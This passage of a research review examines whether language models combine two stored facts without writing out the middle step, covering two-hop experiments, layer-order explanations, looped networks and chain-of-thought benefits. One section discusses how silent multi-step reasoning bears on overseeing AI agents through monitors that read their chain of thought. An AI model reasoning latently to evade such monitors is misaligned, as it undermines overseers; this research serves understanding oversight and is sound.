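It is less clear why naming the friend made the text useless. The sentence about Delia Crane also puts Marcus and Ashford together, with Marcus first. Balesni and colleagues explain the same-document result by the first entity appearing before the third. If that were enough, this text should have worked too. Perhaps the model can predict "Ashford" from "Delia Crane was born in" alone, and so learns little about Marcus. But the same is true of the documents about Russ, where Hay's name comes right before the birthplace. The two experiments also differ in model size, the number of people and how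 much of the network fine-tuning could change, among other things, so it's hard to say which difference matters. Placing two facts side by side doesn't reliably make them combine.

### Several documents in one training sequence

In ordinary pretraining, developers usually join several documents into one long training sequence to avoid wasting computation, a practice called packing. If the model can attend across documents within a sequence, it may learn connections that no single document contains.

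In *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*, Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025) trained open models on the Wikipedia articles behind two sets of multi-hop questions, varying the number of articles packed into each training sequence from one to ten. All the articles in a sequence came from one question's list, so the articles a model would later need often appeared together.

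Packing helped a fair amount. With six articles per sequence, Llama 3.2 3B rose from 57% to 68% on one question set and from 62% to 79% on the other. Llama 3.1 8B gained 8 and 11 points with two articles per sequence. Four to six articles generally worked best. With ten, the smallest model did slightly worse on one of the sets than it did without packing.

The benefit depended on attention between articles. In that smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, packing two articles together raised accuracy from 59% to 64%, but only to 61% when the researchers blocked attention from one article to another. With a larger batch size, blocking it removed the gain. The groupings also had to change on each pass through the data. Training on the same groupings every time gave 57% accuracy, slightly worse than training on each article alone.

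Prato and colleagues call this latent reasoning because the model has to work from memory. But their models write out the titles and contents of the articles they recall before answering, which the paper describes as a form of chain of thought. Packing made that recall much more accurate. For Llama 3.2 3B on the second question set, the share of correctly named articles with wrong contents fell from 22% to 5%. Better recall could account for the whole improvement in the answers, so these results are little evidence of whether packing helps a model combine facts without written reasoning.

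The experiment also deliberately put related articles in the same sequence. If developers group documents at random from a corpus of trillions of words, the two documents needed to answer a given question will rarely share a sequence.

### Why the authors dropped "The Two-Hop Curse"

The first version of the paper, from November 2024, already included the results for facts in one document and facts in the prompt. In that version, Balesni and colleagues took these results to show where the curse stops applying, and wrote that models can combine facts silently only if they have already seen them together. They found some support for this in tests of real-world knowledge. When nine leading models had to answer immediately, they scored zero on more than half of the categories of two-hop questions, and the researchers speculated that the successes came from training documents that contained both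 facts.

A later version of the paper added tests that pair one invented fact with one real one, and the results contradict the claim that models can combine facts only when they appear together. No document had mentioned Nadia Hassan-Virtanen together with Martin Odersky, yet Llama 3 8B could sometimes get from one to the other. Balesni and colleagues therefore dropped the idea of a general curse and changed the title. The new version describes models as "undeniably capable" of latent two-hop reasoning. That is a fair description of what is possible, but a model that reaches about a third of its ceiling is far from reliable.

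The authors also changed their conclusion about safety. In 2024 they suggested that severe limits on latent reasoning would make AI agents easier to oversee, because an agent could then plan only in text that people can read. They now warn that both the failures and the successes may be artifacts of how researchers set up the test. They recommend measuring oversight directly, by giving agents realistic tasks while another model reads their chain of thought and tries to catch misbehavior.

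## Why does the second step fail inside the network?

Researchers have considered three explanations for why Llama 3 8B knew both facts about Russ and Hay but could not combine them within a single forward pass:

- The network must find Hay before it can look up Hay's birthplace. If the layers that hold the birthplace have already run by then, the lookup comes too late.
- The network never works out that Russ's spouse is Hay when the question asks for a city.
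- The network does work out that it is Hay, but represents Hay in a form that later layers can't use for another lookup.

Experiments on small networks suggest that late lookup and unusable form are both real problems. They provide less evidence about whether a model like Llama 3 8B finds Hay in the first place.

### Looking up the second fact too late

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Hopping Too Late* that the second lookup comes too late. They studied how six open models answer two-hop questions about the real world, using 82,020 questions built from Wikidata. For each model, they removed questions it could answer with part of the question missing, as in "The spouse of Imagine is". They then compared the questions a model answered correctly with those it missed despite knowing both facts.

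They used a method called Patchscopes to see what a network had worked out at each layer. At every layer, a network holds a list of numbers for each token, which is its internal state at that point. Patchscopes copies one of these states into a slot in a second prompt, which gets the model to name and describe whatever is in that slot. If the model then writes about John Lennon, the copied state presumably represented him.

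This method found the bridge entity at the last word of a phrase like "the performer of Imagine" in 41% to 78% of cases, mainly from early layers. The final answer appeared later, at the end of the prompt. On questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the bridge first appeared at layer 8.9 on average and the answer at layer 13.5. In four of the six models, the method found the bridge about as often when the model got the two-hop question wrong as when it got it right. Many failures therefore seem to happen after the model has retrieved the bridge.

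Biran and colleagues suspected that the remaining layers sometimes lack the second fact. They tested this by copying an internal state from a later layer into an earlier one and running the network from there, a method they call back-patching. The network then runs some of its layers again with the bridge already in place. At least one such patch produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the missed questions, depending on the model and on which word they patched.

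"At least one" is a generous standard, because a model with 32 layers offers nearly 500 pairs of layers to try, and some may produce the right answer by chance. The timing evidence is mixed. Llama 3 8B found the bridge three layers later on average in the questions it missed, but two of the six models found it slightly earlier in the questions they missed.

Balesni and colleagues argue that late lookup can't explain a failure as complete as the one in the Russ and Hay experiment. If training stores each fact at a random depth, the spouse will be in an earlier layer than the birthplace for about half of the triplets, so the model should answer about half of the questions. It should do better still if training stores some facts in several places. But this argument assumes that the placement is random. If fine-tuning writes every new fact into the same early layers, the model could fail to retrieve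 the birthplace nearly every time.

To force the right order, they taught Llama 3 8B the spouses while changing only layers 0 to 12 of its 32, then the birthplaces while changing only layers 12 to 24, then the two-hop examples with every layer free to change. They ran this cycle twice to limit forgetting between stages. For comparison, they ran the same stages with every layer free to change throughout.

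The model still failed. Its loss on the right answers fell slightly but stayed close to chance. The test is imperfect because training in stages also made the model worse at recalling single facts and at reasoning in writing. But it could still do both to some extent, so it should have gotten at least some two-hop answers right if order had been the only obstacle.

The order in which the layers store the facts does matter in other settings. When Feng, Russell and Steinhardt let OLMo store a new first fact only in its last eight layers, the model mostly lost the ability to build on that fact. Storing the facts in the right order therefore seems necessary but not sufficient.

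### Never identifying the bridge

Ordinary training on a two-hop answer rewards the model only for producing "Showing". It makes no difference to the loss whether the network gets there through Hay or memorizes the answer. Balesni and colleagues therefore added a second term to the loss, which rewarded the network for representing Hay partway through:

L = L_LM + c · L_aux

Here L_LM is the usual loss for predicting text, L_aux is the new term, and c sets how much the new term counts. Let h be the internal state after layer 10, at the last token of the words that describe the bridge entity (the end of "Russ's spouse", say), and let e₂ be the bridge entity, Hay. They tried two versions of the new term:

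- Logit lens: L_aux = CE(e₂, W_U · RMSNorm(h)), with c = 0.01. This treats h as if it were the network's final state. It rescales h (RMSNorm), converts it into a score for every token (W_U), and penalizes the model for giving "Hay" a low probability (CE is the same −ln *p* loss as before).
- Embed lens: L_aux = −cos(W_E e₂, h), with c = 0.1. W_E e₂ is Hay's embedding, the list of numbers that stands for the token "Hay" when it enters the network. The loss is lowest when h points in the same direction as that embedding.

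Both versions worked on the training questions, but on questions about new couples, h showed almost no trace of the right spouse. The logit-lens loss was about 10, or a probability of about 1 in 22,000. The cosine similarity was around 0.2, which is close to chance (a perfect match would be 1). The model had apparently memorized which name to represent for each couple in the training set, and its two-hop accuracy did not improve.

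The experiment can't show whether a model would still fail after identifying Hay, because the training never got it to identify Hay in new questions. Even if it had, the new term would have rewarded the network only for representing the bridge, not for using it in a second lookup, as Balesni and colleagues acknowledge. Llama 3 8B may simply not find the bridge in these questions, at least at the layer and word they checked.

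### Finding the bridge in an unusable form

Balesni and colleagues suspect instead that the network represents Hay differently as an output and as an input. When the model learns that Russ is married to Hay, Hay is an output, and training adjusts the network to make the word "Hay" likely. When it learns Hay's birthplace, Hay is an input that enters at the first layer, and the network has to get from there to "Showing". To answer the two-hop question at once, the network must use the Hay it has just produced as the starting point for another lookup. Nothing in training has made the output form of Hay resemble the input form, so the second lookup may fail even though the network has found the right person.

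They offer this as speculation, but researchers can test it in small networks, where they control all the training data. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) set up the design that most later work has followed. They invented 2,000 entities and 200 relations, gave each entity 20 random facts, and trained an eight-layer network on all 40,000 facts. They also trained it on two-hop combinations, using only facts from a pool containing 95% of the total. The other 5% appeared in training only on their own. I'll call the facts in the pool practiced and the others isolated.

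After about 14,000 steps, the network had fit its training data but could answer at most 9% of new two-hop questions about practiced facts. With around 50 times as much training, that rose to nearly 100%. Researchers use the term grokking for this kind of improvement long after a network has memorized its training data. On questions that combined two isolated facts, accuracy stayed at zero even after 2 million steps.

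Wang and colleagues then changed internal states one at a time to see which ones affected the answer. After grokking, the lower layers looked up the first fact and the upper layers looked up the second. The upper layers therefore needed their own copy of any fact that served as a second step. Storing that copy helped the network fit its training data only if the training combinations used the fact as a second step.

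A comparison task supports this account. Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of network on entities' attributes, such as age, and on comparisons, such as which of two entities is younger. This time the network generalized to isolated facts. A comparison also needs two facts, but neither lookup depends on the other, so the network can look up both at once in its lower layers and doesn't need a second copy of them.

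In that work, the failed two-hop questions used isolated facts for both steps, so it wasn't clear which step caused the failures. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, tested the steps separately and found that the second one did. They also removed certain facts from the second step of the training combinations but kept them in the first. The network then failed on new questions that needed those facts in the second step, and did as well as before on the rest.

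Ye and colleagues also found that a network can represent the bridge in a readable form without being able to use it. When their network had memorized its training data but could answer almost no new questions, they could already read the right bridge from its internal state 92% of the time for practiced facts. As accuracy improved, the network's states for the same entity, reached through different facts, grew more alike.

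### Inside an eight-layer network

Zhang and colleagues used the same design to find out why an isolated fact fails as a second step. In their eight-layer network, the bridge was clearly readable by layer 5, and the final answer began to emerge at layer 6.

They first checked whether it matters how the network arrives at the bridge. Suppose Hay is Russ's spouse and also Nell's neighbor. While the network was working on a question about Russ's spouse, they replaced its layer-5 state for Hay with the state it had formed for Nell's neighbor. If the network still gave the right answer, the two states were interchangeable.

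Early in training, the states were rarely interchangeable. States from practiced facts became interchangeable first, at about the time the network began to answer questions that combined two practiced facts. States from isolated facts followed later, as the network began to answer questions whose first fact was isolated. Replacing the state with random noise ruined the answer, so the network was using it. By the end of training, the network could usually get to the bridge from an isolated fact and represent it in the usual form.

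The second step fails because the upper layers have never had to look up a fact that the network sees only on its own. When the network trains on the fact that Hay was born in Showing, the lower layers do the entire lookup. By layer 5 the state already represents Showing, and the upper layers only have to turn that into an output. In the two-hop question, the upper layers receive Hay and have to look up Hay's birthplace themselves.

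Two results support this. For single facts, a linear formula could predict the network's final state almost perfectly from its state at layer 5, as one would expect if the upper layers were only converting an answer that already existed. The formula was much less accurate at that layer for two-hop questions. Blocking attention to stop layers 6 to 8 from drawing on the entity had little effect on single facts, but stopping them from drawing on the bridge cut two-hop accuracy to nearly zero.

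They then tried to fix the problem by training only the upper layers on the isolated facts, feeding in internal states for the entity and the relation instead of the usual tokens. They added no two-hop examples of these facts, but they alternated this with ordinary training so that the network would keep its other abilities. After 7,750 steps, compared with 3.5 million for the original training, accuracy had risen substantially on questions with an isolated second fact. I find this more convincing than the measurements because it changes the proposed cause directly.

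A more general fix is to share parameters between the lower and upper layers. Zhang and colleagues gave the top four layers the same parameters as the bottom four, which amounts to running one four-layer block twice. In principle, the second run can then look up anything the first can. Wang and colleagues had found earlier that this kind of sharing lets a network combine isolated facts, though it learns to do so slowly.

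| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary network | Looped network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practiced | Practiced | about 100% | 100% |
| Isolated | Practiced | over 80% | 97% |
| Practiced | Isolated | near 0% | 97% |
| Isolated | Isolated | near 0% | 84% |

An appendix gives lower figures for an eight-layer looped network, about 80% when the first fact was isolated and 60% when both were. It also reports that deeper looped networks do better. The fix also helped with Wikidata facts in natural language, where a looped network scored 79% when only the second fact was isolated and 66% when both were.

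### Missing facts or mismatched forms?

Looping gives the second step access to every fact available to the first, and it also pushes the network to represent an entity it has inferred the same way it represents one it has read. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the similarity between the bridge's state at layer 5 and the state for its written name at layer 1 rose from roughly 0 to 0.81. It is hard to tell from this which of the two changes helped the second step succeed.

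*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) shows the importance of access to the facts. It compares a four-layer block run twice with an ordinary eight-layer network that does the same amount of computation. The ordinary network could find the bridge from isolated facts but never managed the second step. The looped network learned to combine isolated facts after about 7,000 passes through the training data, or about 2,000 when the block was run four times.

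Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoLoop*, made the test harder. They invented two non-overlapping populations of 500 entities and trained a looped network on single facts about both, but on two-hop questions about only the first. This setup is closer to the Russ and Hay experiment, in which the people in the test questions never appeared in two-hop training examples. The network answered 71.1% of new two-hop questions about the first population and only 8.3% about the second.

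The network could recall every fact in a single run of the block, and after the first run it gave the right bridge entity a probability of practically 1. But its internal state for that entity was not very similar to the entity's embedding, which is the form the block had learned to take as input. For the second population, their cosine similarity was 0.27.

Fu and colleagues then adjusted that one state between the two runs:

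h ← (1 − α) · h + α · Norm(W[b])

Here b is the entity the network gave the highest probability, W[b] is its embedding, and α sets how much of the embedding to mix in. Accuracy on the second population rose from 8.3% to 25.9% with α at 0.1, and approached 100% with α at about 0.5. The network had no further training, and the adjustment added no new information, since b came from the network's own state. In this network, then, nearly all of the remaining failure came from how it represented the bridge.

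*Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that a simplified network learns two-hop reasoning only if its training includes examples that map the bridge entity to itself. These examples lead the network to represent the first entity and the bridge similarly, so what it has learned about the bridge carries over to the first entity. Without them, the two representations stay almost unrelated, however well the network learns the individual facts.

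The first step is easier in these small-network experiments than in ordinary language. In their symbolic format, a two-hop question starts with the same two tokens as a single-fact question, such as "Russ" and "spouse". A network processes each token using only the text up to that point. As Ye and colleagues note, its state at "spouse" is therefore the same in both cases, and training on the single fact has already taught it to produce "Hay" there. In English, a model can learn the fact from "Russ is married to Hay" without ever having to produce "Hay" right after "Russ's spouse". Llama 3 8B could therefore be failing earlier than the small networks do, before the form of the bridge matters.

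### Do real models take the steps in order?

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, dispute an assumption behind every explanation so far, that a successful network finds the bridge before the answer. Their evidence comes from models trained on real text. They applied Patchscopes to GPT-J-6B, an older open model, and Llama 3 8B, using real-world questions with two to four steps. In four-step questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the final answer became readable at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. A network that worked strictly step by step could not have the final answer before the first bridge entity.

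Liu and colleagues propose that early layers retrieve many facts related to the question, sometimes including the final answer, and that attention in later layers selects the relevant ones. On this view, finding the bridge first is the most common route to the answer, but not the only one.

The evidence is weaker for two-step questions. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge becomes readable at layer 4.6 on average and the answer at layer 10.1, which agrees with the older picture. But individual questions vary a lot. Among two-step questions where both items were readable, the answer came first 37% of the time, compared with 70% for four-step questions.

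Even for four-step questions, the reversal is fairly fragile. In GPT-J, the final answer appeared about four layers after the first bridge. Patchscopes is noisy in early layers, where its output can include a common country or city by chance. When Liu and colleagues filtered out less relevant outputs, the reversal in Llama 3 8B remained, but one filter shrank the gap to about 0.2 layers.

An answer that can be read from the early layers may also have little influence on what the model says. Liu and colleagues tested this by disturbing internal states in those layers. In GPT-J, disturbing the states at the end of the prompt did more damage than disturbing those at the subject of the question, but in Llama 3 8B it did much less. Llama 3 8B, the stronger model, seems to rely less on early guesses.

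I don't think this undermines the explanations for why invented facts fail to combine. Early layers can retrieve Yoko Ono from "Imagine" because the two are associated in pretraining data, but no training text associates Russ with Showing. The evidence from real facts does become harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues suggest that back-patching works by strengthening early recall of the answer. If so, its success would not show that the second lookup had come too late. Correct answers to real-world questions probably come from a mixture of ordered steps and shortcuts, as researchers found when they traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

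### Why a familiar second fact helps

Any explanation also has to account for Llama 3 8B's partial success at combining an invented fact with a real one, such as naming the creator of Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language.

That success shows that models can sometimes identify a bridge silently, since Llama had to get from Nadia to Scala. They may still fail to identify unfamiliar bridges such as Hay. Random layer order still can't explain the complete failure with two invented facts. The layer-order explanation fits much better if fine-tuning puts new facts in early layers, while pretraining has made familiar ones available in later layers too.

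Another possible explanation is that fine-tuned facts work as a first step but not as a second, as the small networks would suggest. Fine-tuning can't simply make facts hard to combine with anything, because, as Balesni and colleagues point out, a fine-tuned fact does combine with a natural one. In that case, Nadia's favorite language is like an isolated first fact. Scala's creator is like a practiced second fact, because pretraining data contains plenty of text that refers to things by description and then says something about them. Zhang and colleagues found that their ordinary network could handle this combination but could not combine two isolated facts, which is the case Russ and Hay correspond to.

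This account does not easily explain why OLMo succeeded in using a new fact about Tokyo's mayor as a second step. The explanation based on form fits this result better. Tokyo is familiar, so pretraining may have given the network one way of representing it that works whether the text names the city or only describes it. The network could then use a new fact attached to that representation in both cases. Pretraining did not prepare the network in this way for Hay.

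*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) offers some support for this. It tests pretrained models on a repetition task and concludes that they learn during pretraining to connect an entity's output form with its input form. But being able to repeat a word can't be enough. "Hay" is an ordinary English word, which Llama 3 8B can surely repeat. The model may lack a settled representation of Hay as a person, one that it can reach through a description and that also leads to a birthplace.

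One could test this by joining two invented facts at a well-known entity. A model could learn from one document that an invented person lives in Tokyo, and from another that Tokyo has an invented mayor. If a familiar bridge is what matters, the model should often name the mayor of that person's city without writing out its reasoning. If the second fact must already have served as a second step in training, the model should fail, as it did with Russ and Hay.

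## Why does writing out the middle step restore the answer?

If the second lookup comes too late, or if the network holds Hay in a form that later layers can't use, then writing down Hay's name should solve the problem.

In the training examples with written reasoning, the answer to the question about Russ reads "The person Russ is married to, Hay, was born in Showing." To write the spouse's name, the model needs only one fact, and it outputs "Hay". The system adds that token to the text, so in later passes "Hay" enters at the first layer as input, just as it did when the model learned where Hay was born. When the model has to name the city, the text ends with "Hay, was born in", which is almost the wording it trained on.

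Each lookup now starts at the bottom of the network and can use all 32 layers of Llama 3 8B. It no longer matters whether the model stores the spouse above or below the birthplace, because the two lookups happen in separate passes. The form Hay took inside the network doesn't matter either, because the output step turns it into one definite token. Fu and colleagues did something similar by hand when they mixed the bridge entity's embedding back into their looped network.

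More passes alone would not have the same effect. Through attention, a later pass can draw on the internal states of earlier ones, but each layer receives only what the layer below it produced. If the network first identifies Hay at layer 20 of one pass, the next pass can't use that result before layer 21. The result can reach the first layer of a later pass only if the model outputs it as a token.

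Written steps also provide more training signal. The loss on a written answer depends on both "Hay" and "Showing", so training corrects each step separately, as Balesni and colleagues point out.

### Training a small network to write the bridge

*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Explicit CoT Training* (Yao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of training in the eight-layer setup that Wang and colleagues introduced. One version learned to output only the final entity, while the other learned to output the bridge entity first.

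As before, the answer-only network never learned to combine isolated facts (those missing from the two-hop examples), but the network that wrote the bridge did. It also answered new questions about practiced facts almost perfectly after about 4,000 steps, far sooner than the answer-only network. Two layers were enough, which makes sense if each pass has to retrieve only one fact.

The researchers changed internal states one at a time to see which parts of the text each step relied on. The network used the first entity and the first relation to find the bridge. Once it had written the bridge, it worked out the answer from the bridge and the second relation, and no longer used the first two tokens. In the saga, Russ would have no further influence once "Hay" is in the text.

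But the network learned a fairly narrow skill. After training on two-step examples, it could answer the two overlapping halves of a three-step question separately, but not the whole question. It quickly learned to answer three-step questions once the training data included some.

Yao and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to write the bridge for real-world questions, but the evidence is weak because they report only a falling test loss and one example. In that example, the model begins its answer with "Washington" even though the training examples put the country first. Balesni and colleagues' good scores on invented facts are much better evidence that written steps help larger models.

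### Does a model have to store each fact twice?

If an ordinary network can use a fact as a second step only when its later layers hold a copy of it, then answering two-hop questions without writing out the middle step should take up more of the network's storage. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) tried to measure this in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*.

They measured storage in bits. If a fact has V equally likely answers, learning it takes log₂ V bits, so naming someone's boss from among 1,000 people takes about 10. A model's loss, converted to bits, shows how much it still has to learn:

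bits learned = bits in the dataset − bits of loss remaining on the answers

In a 2024 part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li found that well-trained models store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter.

Johnston and colleagues invented between 1,000 and 250,000 people, each with 17 relations to other people and four further attributes. They trained small models from scratch on questions about them, and considered three ways a model might answer the two-hop questions. For N people and R relations, leaving out the names and the four attributes, the storage needed is:

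| How the model answers | Bits needed | With 1,000 people and 17 relations |
|---|---|---|
| Memorizes every two-hop answer | N · R² · log₂ N | about 2.9 million |
| Stores each fact twice, once for each step | 2 · N · R · log₂ N | about 340,000 |
| Stores each fact once and reuses it | N · R · log₂ N | about 170,000 |

When the models had to answer immediately, their storage fit the second row far better than the others. When they wrote out the bridge, they learned more than they could have if they had stored every fact twice, and their storage came close to the third row.

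The models' answers to new questions mostly agreed with this. Without written reasoning, a model could use a fact in a given position only if some two-hop training question had used it there. With written reasoning, models could always use a second fact that had never served as a second step. But they never correctly answered questions that started from a person who had not started any two-hop question in training. Llama 3 8B did this with Russ, so the problem may be specific to tiny models trained on a single question template. Johnston and colleagues suspect their models had learned which names tend to appear in which position.

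The storage figures depend on an uncertain estimate of how many bits a model stores per parameter. The same researchers measured only about 1.6 for one-hop questions, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of about 3.6. These estimates differ by more than the factor of two the researchers were trying to detect. The contrast between silent and written answers is more reliable than either figure, because both types of answer come from the same kind of network. When the researchers used trained classifiers to look for the bridge inside their models, they found it no easier to read in models that seemed to combine facts than in models that had memorized the answers.

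Looped networks provide some independent support, since they can also use one stored copy for several steps. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* that looped models still stored about 2 bits per parameter but learned three-hop questions from fewer examples. Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) studied how such a network passes a result from one loop to the next in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* When they replaced the part of the internal state that represented the current entity, the later entities and the final answer changed to match. When they swapped in a representation of the same entity reached through a different relation, the answer stayed the same in over 99.5% of cases. So the later steps depended on which entity the network had reached and hardly at all on the relation it had used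 to reach it, as they do when the model has written "Hay".

If large models store facts in a similar way, they would need a second copy of a fact to build on it silently. Training would create that copy mainly for facts that many texts build on. A fact from a handful of fine-tuning documents would probably get only one copy, so the model might be able to build on it only in writing.

### Recalling an attribute without being able to use it

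Allen-Zhu and Li had already found a closely related failure in 2023, in another part of *Physics of Language Models*. They invented 100,000 people and wrote five biographies of each, varying the wording and sentence order. After pretraining on these, a 12-layer model could give nearly everyone's birth date and 98% of their college majors.

They then fine-tuned the model to use those attributes. Some questions asked whether a person's birth month was an even number, or which of two people was born in a later month. Others relied on a "luckiness" score from 0 to 99 that the researchers had arbitrarily assigned to each of 100 majors. In one version of the training, the examples gave only the answer. In another, half of the examples stated the attribute first, as in "October; September. No." The researchers tested the model on people who had appeared in the biographies but not in the fine-tuning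 questions.

| Question | People in training | Guessing | Trained on answers only | Trained on both, answering at once | Trained on both, writing the attribute first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 10,000 | 50.0% | 75.9% | 80.3% | 94.2% |
| Is the birth month even? | 50,000 | 50.0% | 95.3% | 97.5% | 99.5% |
| Who was born in a later month? | 50,000 | 54.2% | 85.6% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
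| Whose major is luckier? | 50,000 | 50.5% | 53.9% | 55.0% | 99.6% |
| How much luckier is it? | 50,000 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 98.4% |

The model needed thousands of examples to learn to sort 12 months into two groups without first writing out the month. With majors, it learned almost nothing. Allen-Zhu and Li also tried a larger model, with data on 5 million people and 2.5 million training examples, but its accuracy at comparing majors was still barely better than guessing. Including the written-out attribute in training did little to improve the answers the model gave immediately.

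In one exception, the model could silently replace a major with its luckiness score 91.7% of the time, but when it had to sort those scores into five groups, it was right only 31.6% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It seems to have learned the score as a new name for each major, without being able to do much else with it.

A simpler test shows how much recall can depend on the preceding words. The biographies gave dates in the form "October 2, 1996", so the models learned to produce the year after the month and day. Models that could recall the whole date sometimes failed when asked for the year alone. Writing the full date helped because the month and day were then in the text before the year.

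These results may reflect the limits of fine-tuning more than what a network can do in principle. The researchers trained only a small set of added parameters (changing the whole network worked even worse), whereas Wang and colleagues got a small network to compare isolated facts by training it on comparisons from scratch. But large models can have this weakness too. GPT-4 gave the correct birth dates 99% of the time, but it correctly identified the older of two celebrities only 71.1% of the time for people born between 1900 and 1950. For those born in the first decade of that period, its accuracy was 52.3%.

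### Where written reasoning falls short

A written step helps only if it's correct. If the model writes the wrong spouse, it will probably look up the wrong person's birthplace, especially if it has stopped using "Russ" by then, as the small network did. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all k steps right with probability pᵏ. At 95% per step, it gets all of ten steps right about 60% of the time.

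Allen-Zhu and Li's results follow this arithmetic fairly closely. In one version of a task that asked for the difference between two people's birth months, the model wrote each month correctly 78.1% of the time. It should therefore have answered correctly in 61% of cases, or 64.2% with lucky guesses included. Its actual score was 61.5%.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. On one set of factual questions, the model answered correctly 71.1% of the time when every fact in its reasoning was right, and 32.2% of the time when at least one was wrong. Part of this gap arises because harder questions lead to more errors in both the reasoning and the final answer. When the researchers compared different attempts at the same question, the gap was much smaller but still present.

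Some of the benefit may also come from the extra computation. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, first-attempt accuracy still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one test and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. With real reasoning, the model scored 27.9% and 56.9%, so the filler recovered most of the gain. But about nine in ten questions on the first test, and all of those on the second, needed only one fact, so there was usually no middle step to write out. The content of the reasoning also mattered, since giving the model related facts from its earlier reasoning helped considerably more than giving it meaningless text of similar length. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, where the model did have to use one fact to reach another answer, padding the answer with dots made no noticeable difference.

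The model also has to recall the right fact. Reasoning can help, because a few related facts may help the model recall one that it could not recall from the question alone. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) argues that reasoning improves factual answers mainly by helping recall, and that this works only if the model has stored the fact.

Two-hop questions make recall unusually easy, because a phrase like "Russ's spouse" identifies the fact to write down first. An ordinary request contains no such cue. For example, a model may have learned from documents that its developer's assistant replies in German. It could use that fact if it wrote it down, but nothing in a question about the weather would prompt it to do so.

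## How well do the newest models combine facts they already know?

Recent models combine facts from pretraining far better than Llama 3 8B combined the facts about Russ and Hay. It's hard to say how much better, because real facts may have appeared together in the training data.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) give an example in which a model must name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, by completing a sentence that ends in "the country of". She was born in 1984 and Los Angeles hosted that year's Games, so the answer is the United States. A model can get this right without retrieving 1984. Johansson is American, so her name and "United States" appear together on many web pages. "United States" is also a common way to finish any sentence that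 ends in "the country of", whoever the sentence is about.

This problem affects earlier results. Yang and colleagues checked the celebrity questions that Press and colleagues had used to measure the compositionality gap. For 85% of the questions, the celebrity and the answer appeared together in at least one document in a single public training corpus. This makes it hard to rule out that a model took a shortcut, though it doesn't prove that one did.

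### What was left without shortcuts

To build a cleaner test, the team paired facts that are well known individually but rarely mentioned together, which gave about 100,000 questions. They then dropped every question whose starting entity and answer appeared together in any of 4.8 billion documents from six public corpora, leaving 7,232.

They removed more cases during testing. If a model answered correctly, they asked again with the key detail missing, for instance with "the person" in place of Johansson's name. If the model still gave the right answer, they assumed it might be guessing and dropped the question. They also dropped cases where the model wrote the year first or listed several candidates. Their score is 100% minus the compositionality gap on the questions that remained.

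They tested 41 models from 2024 and earlier. The two best were:

| Model | All questions | Bridge is a country | Bridge is a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.4% | 82.6% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 7.6% | 84.5% | 5.7% |

When GPT-4o could write out its reasoning, it scored 92.8%.

About 96% of the questions (6,975 of 7,232) have a year as the bridge, and well over half ask who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in someone's birth year. An overall score of 8% therefore mostly reflects how badly these models looked things up by year. Only 166 questions have a country as the bridge, probably because a person and a fact about their country so often appear in the same document. The country scores are impressive, but they are based on few questions.

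Yang and colleagues speculate that models do well with countries because pretraining often presents facts about countries together or already combined. In a smaller model, Mistral 7B, they could read the bridge entity from the internal states more often when it was a country than when it was a year.

Their cleanest evidence comes from OLMo 7B, whose pretraining data is public, so they could confirm that the starting entity and the answer never shared a training sequence. They checked 557 copies of the model saved during pretraining. In 110 cases, the model knew both facts at some point and didn't seem to be guessing. In 13 of these, it also answered the two-hop question correctly at some point, and in 12 of those 13 it had learned the single facts first. The rate is low, but these successes show that ordinary pretraining can teach even a small model to combine some facts it never saw together.

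### A real path beside a shortcut

Filtering shows whether a model can manage without shortcuts, but not what it does when one is available. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in 2025 by tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is".

Researchers used attribution graphs, a method that breaks a network's internal states into features and estimates how strongly each feature affects the others. Features are patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognizable concept. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which shows that the middle step influenced the answer.

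The graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. The model was combining two facts and using a learned association at the same time, so a correct answer may not be explained by just one of the two. However, attribution graphs describe a substitute network that only approximates the original, and the team found the graphs' explanations satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

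### Greenblatt's test

The score of 60% for Gemini 3 Pro comes from a test by Ryan Greenblatt, made up of odd combinations like the question about the element whose atomic number is Tesla's age at death. (Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon.)

Every chain starts from a whole number. Usually a fact supplies it, such as an element's atomic number, someone's age at death, or the number of seats a US state has in the House of Representatives. The number then picks out something else:

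- the element with that atomic number;
- the state that was that many places down the list to join the US;
- the winner of a certain award in 1900 plus that number.

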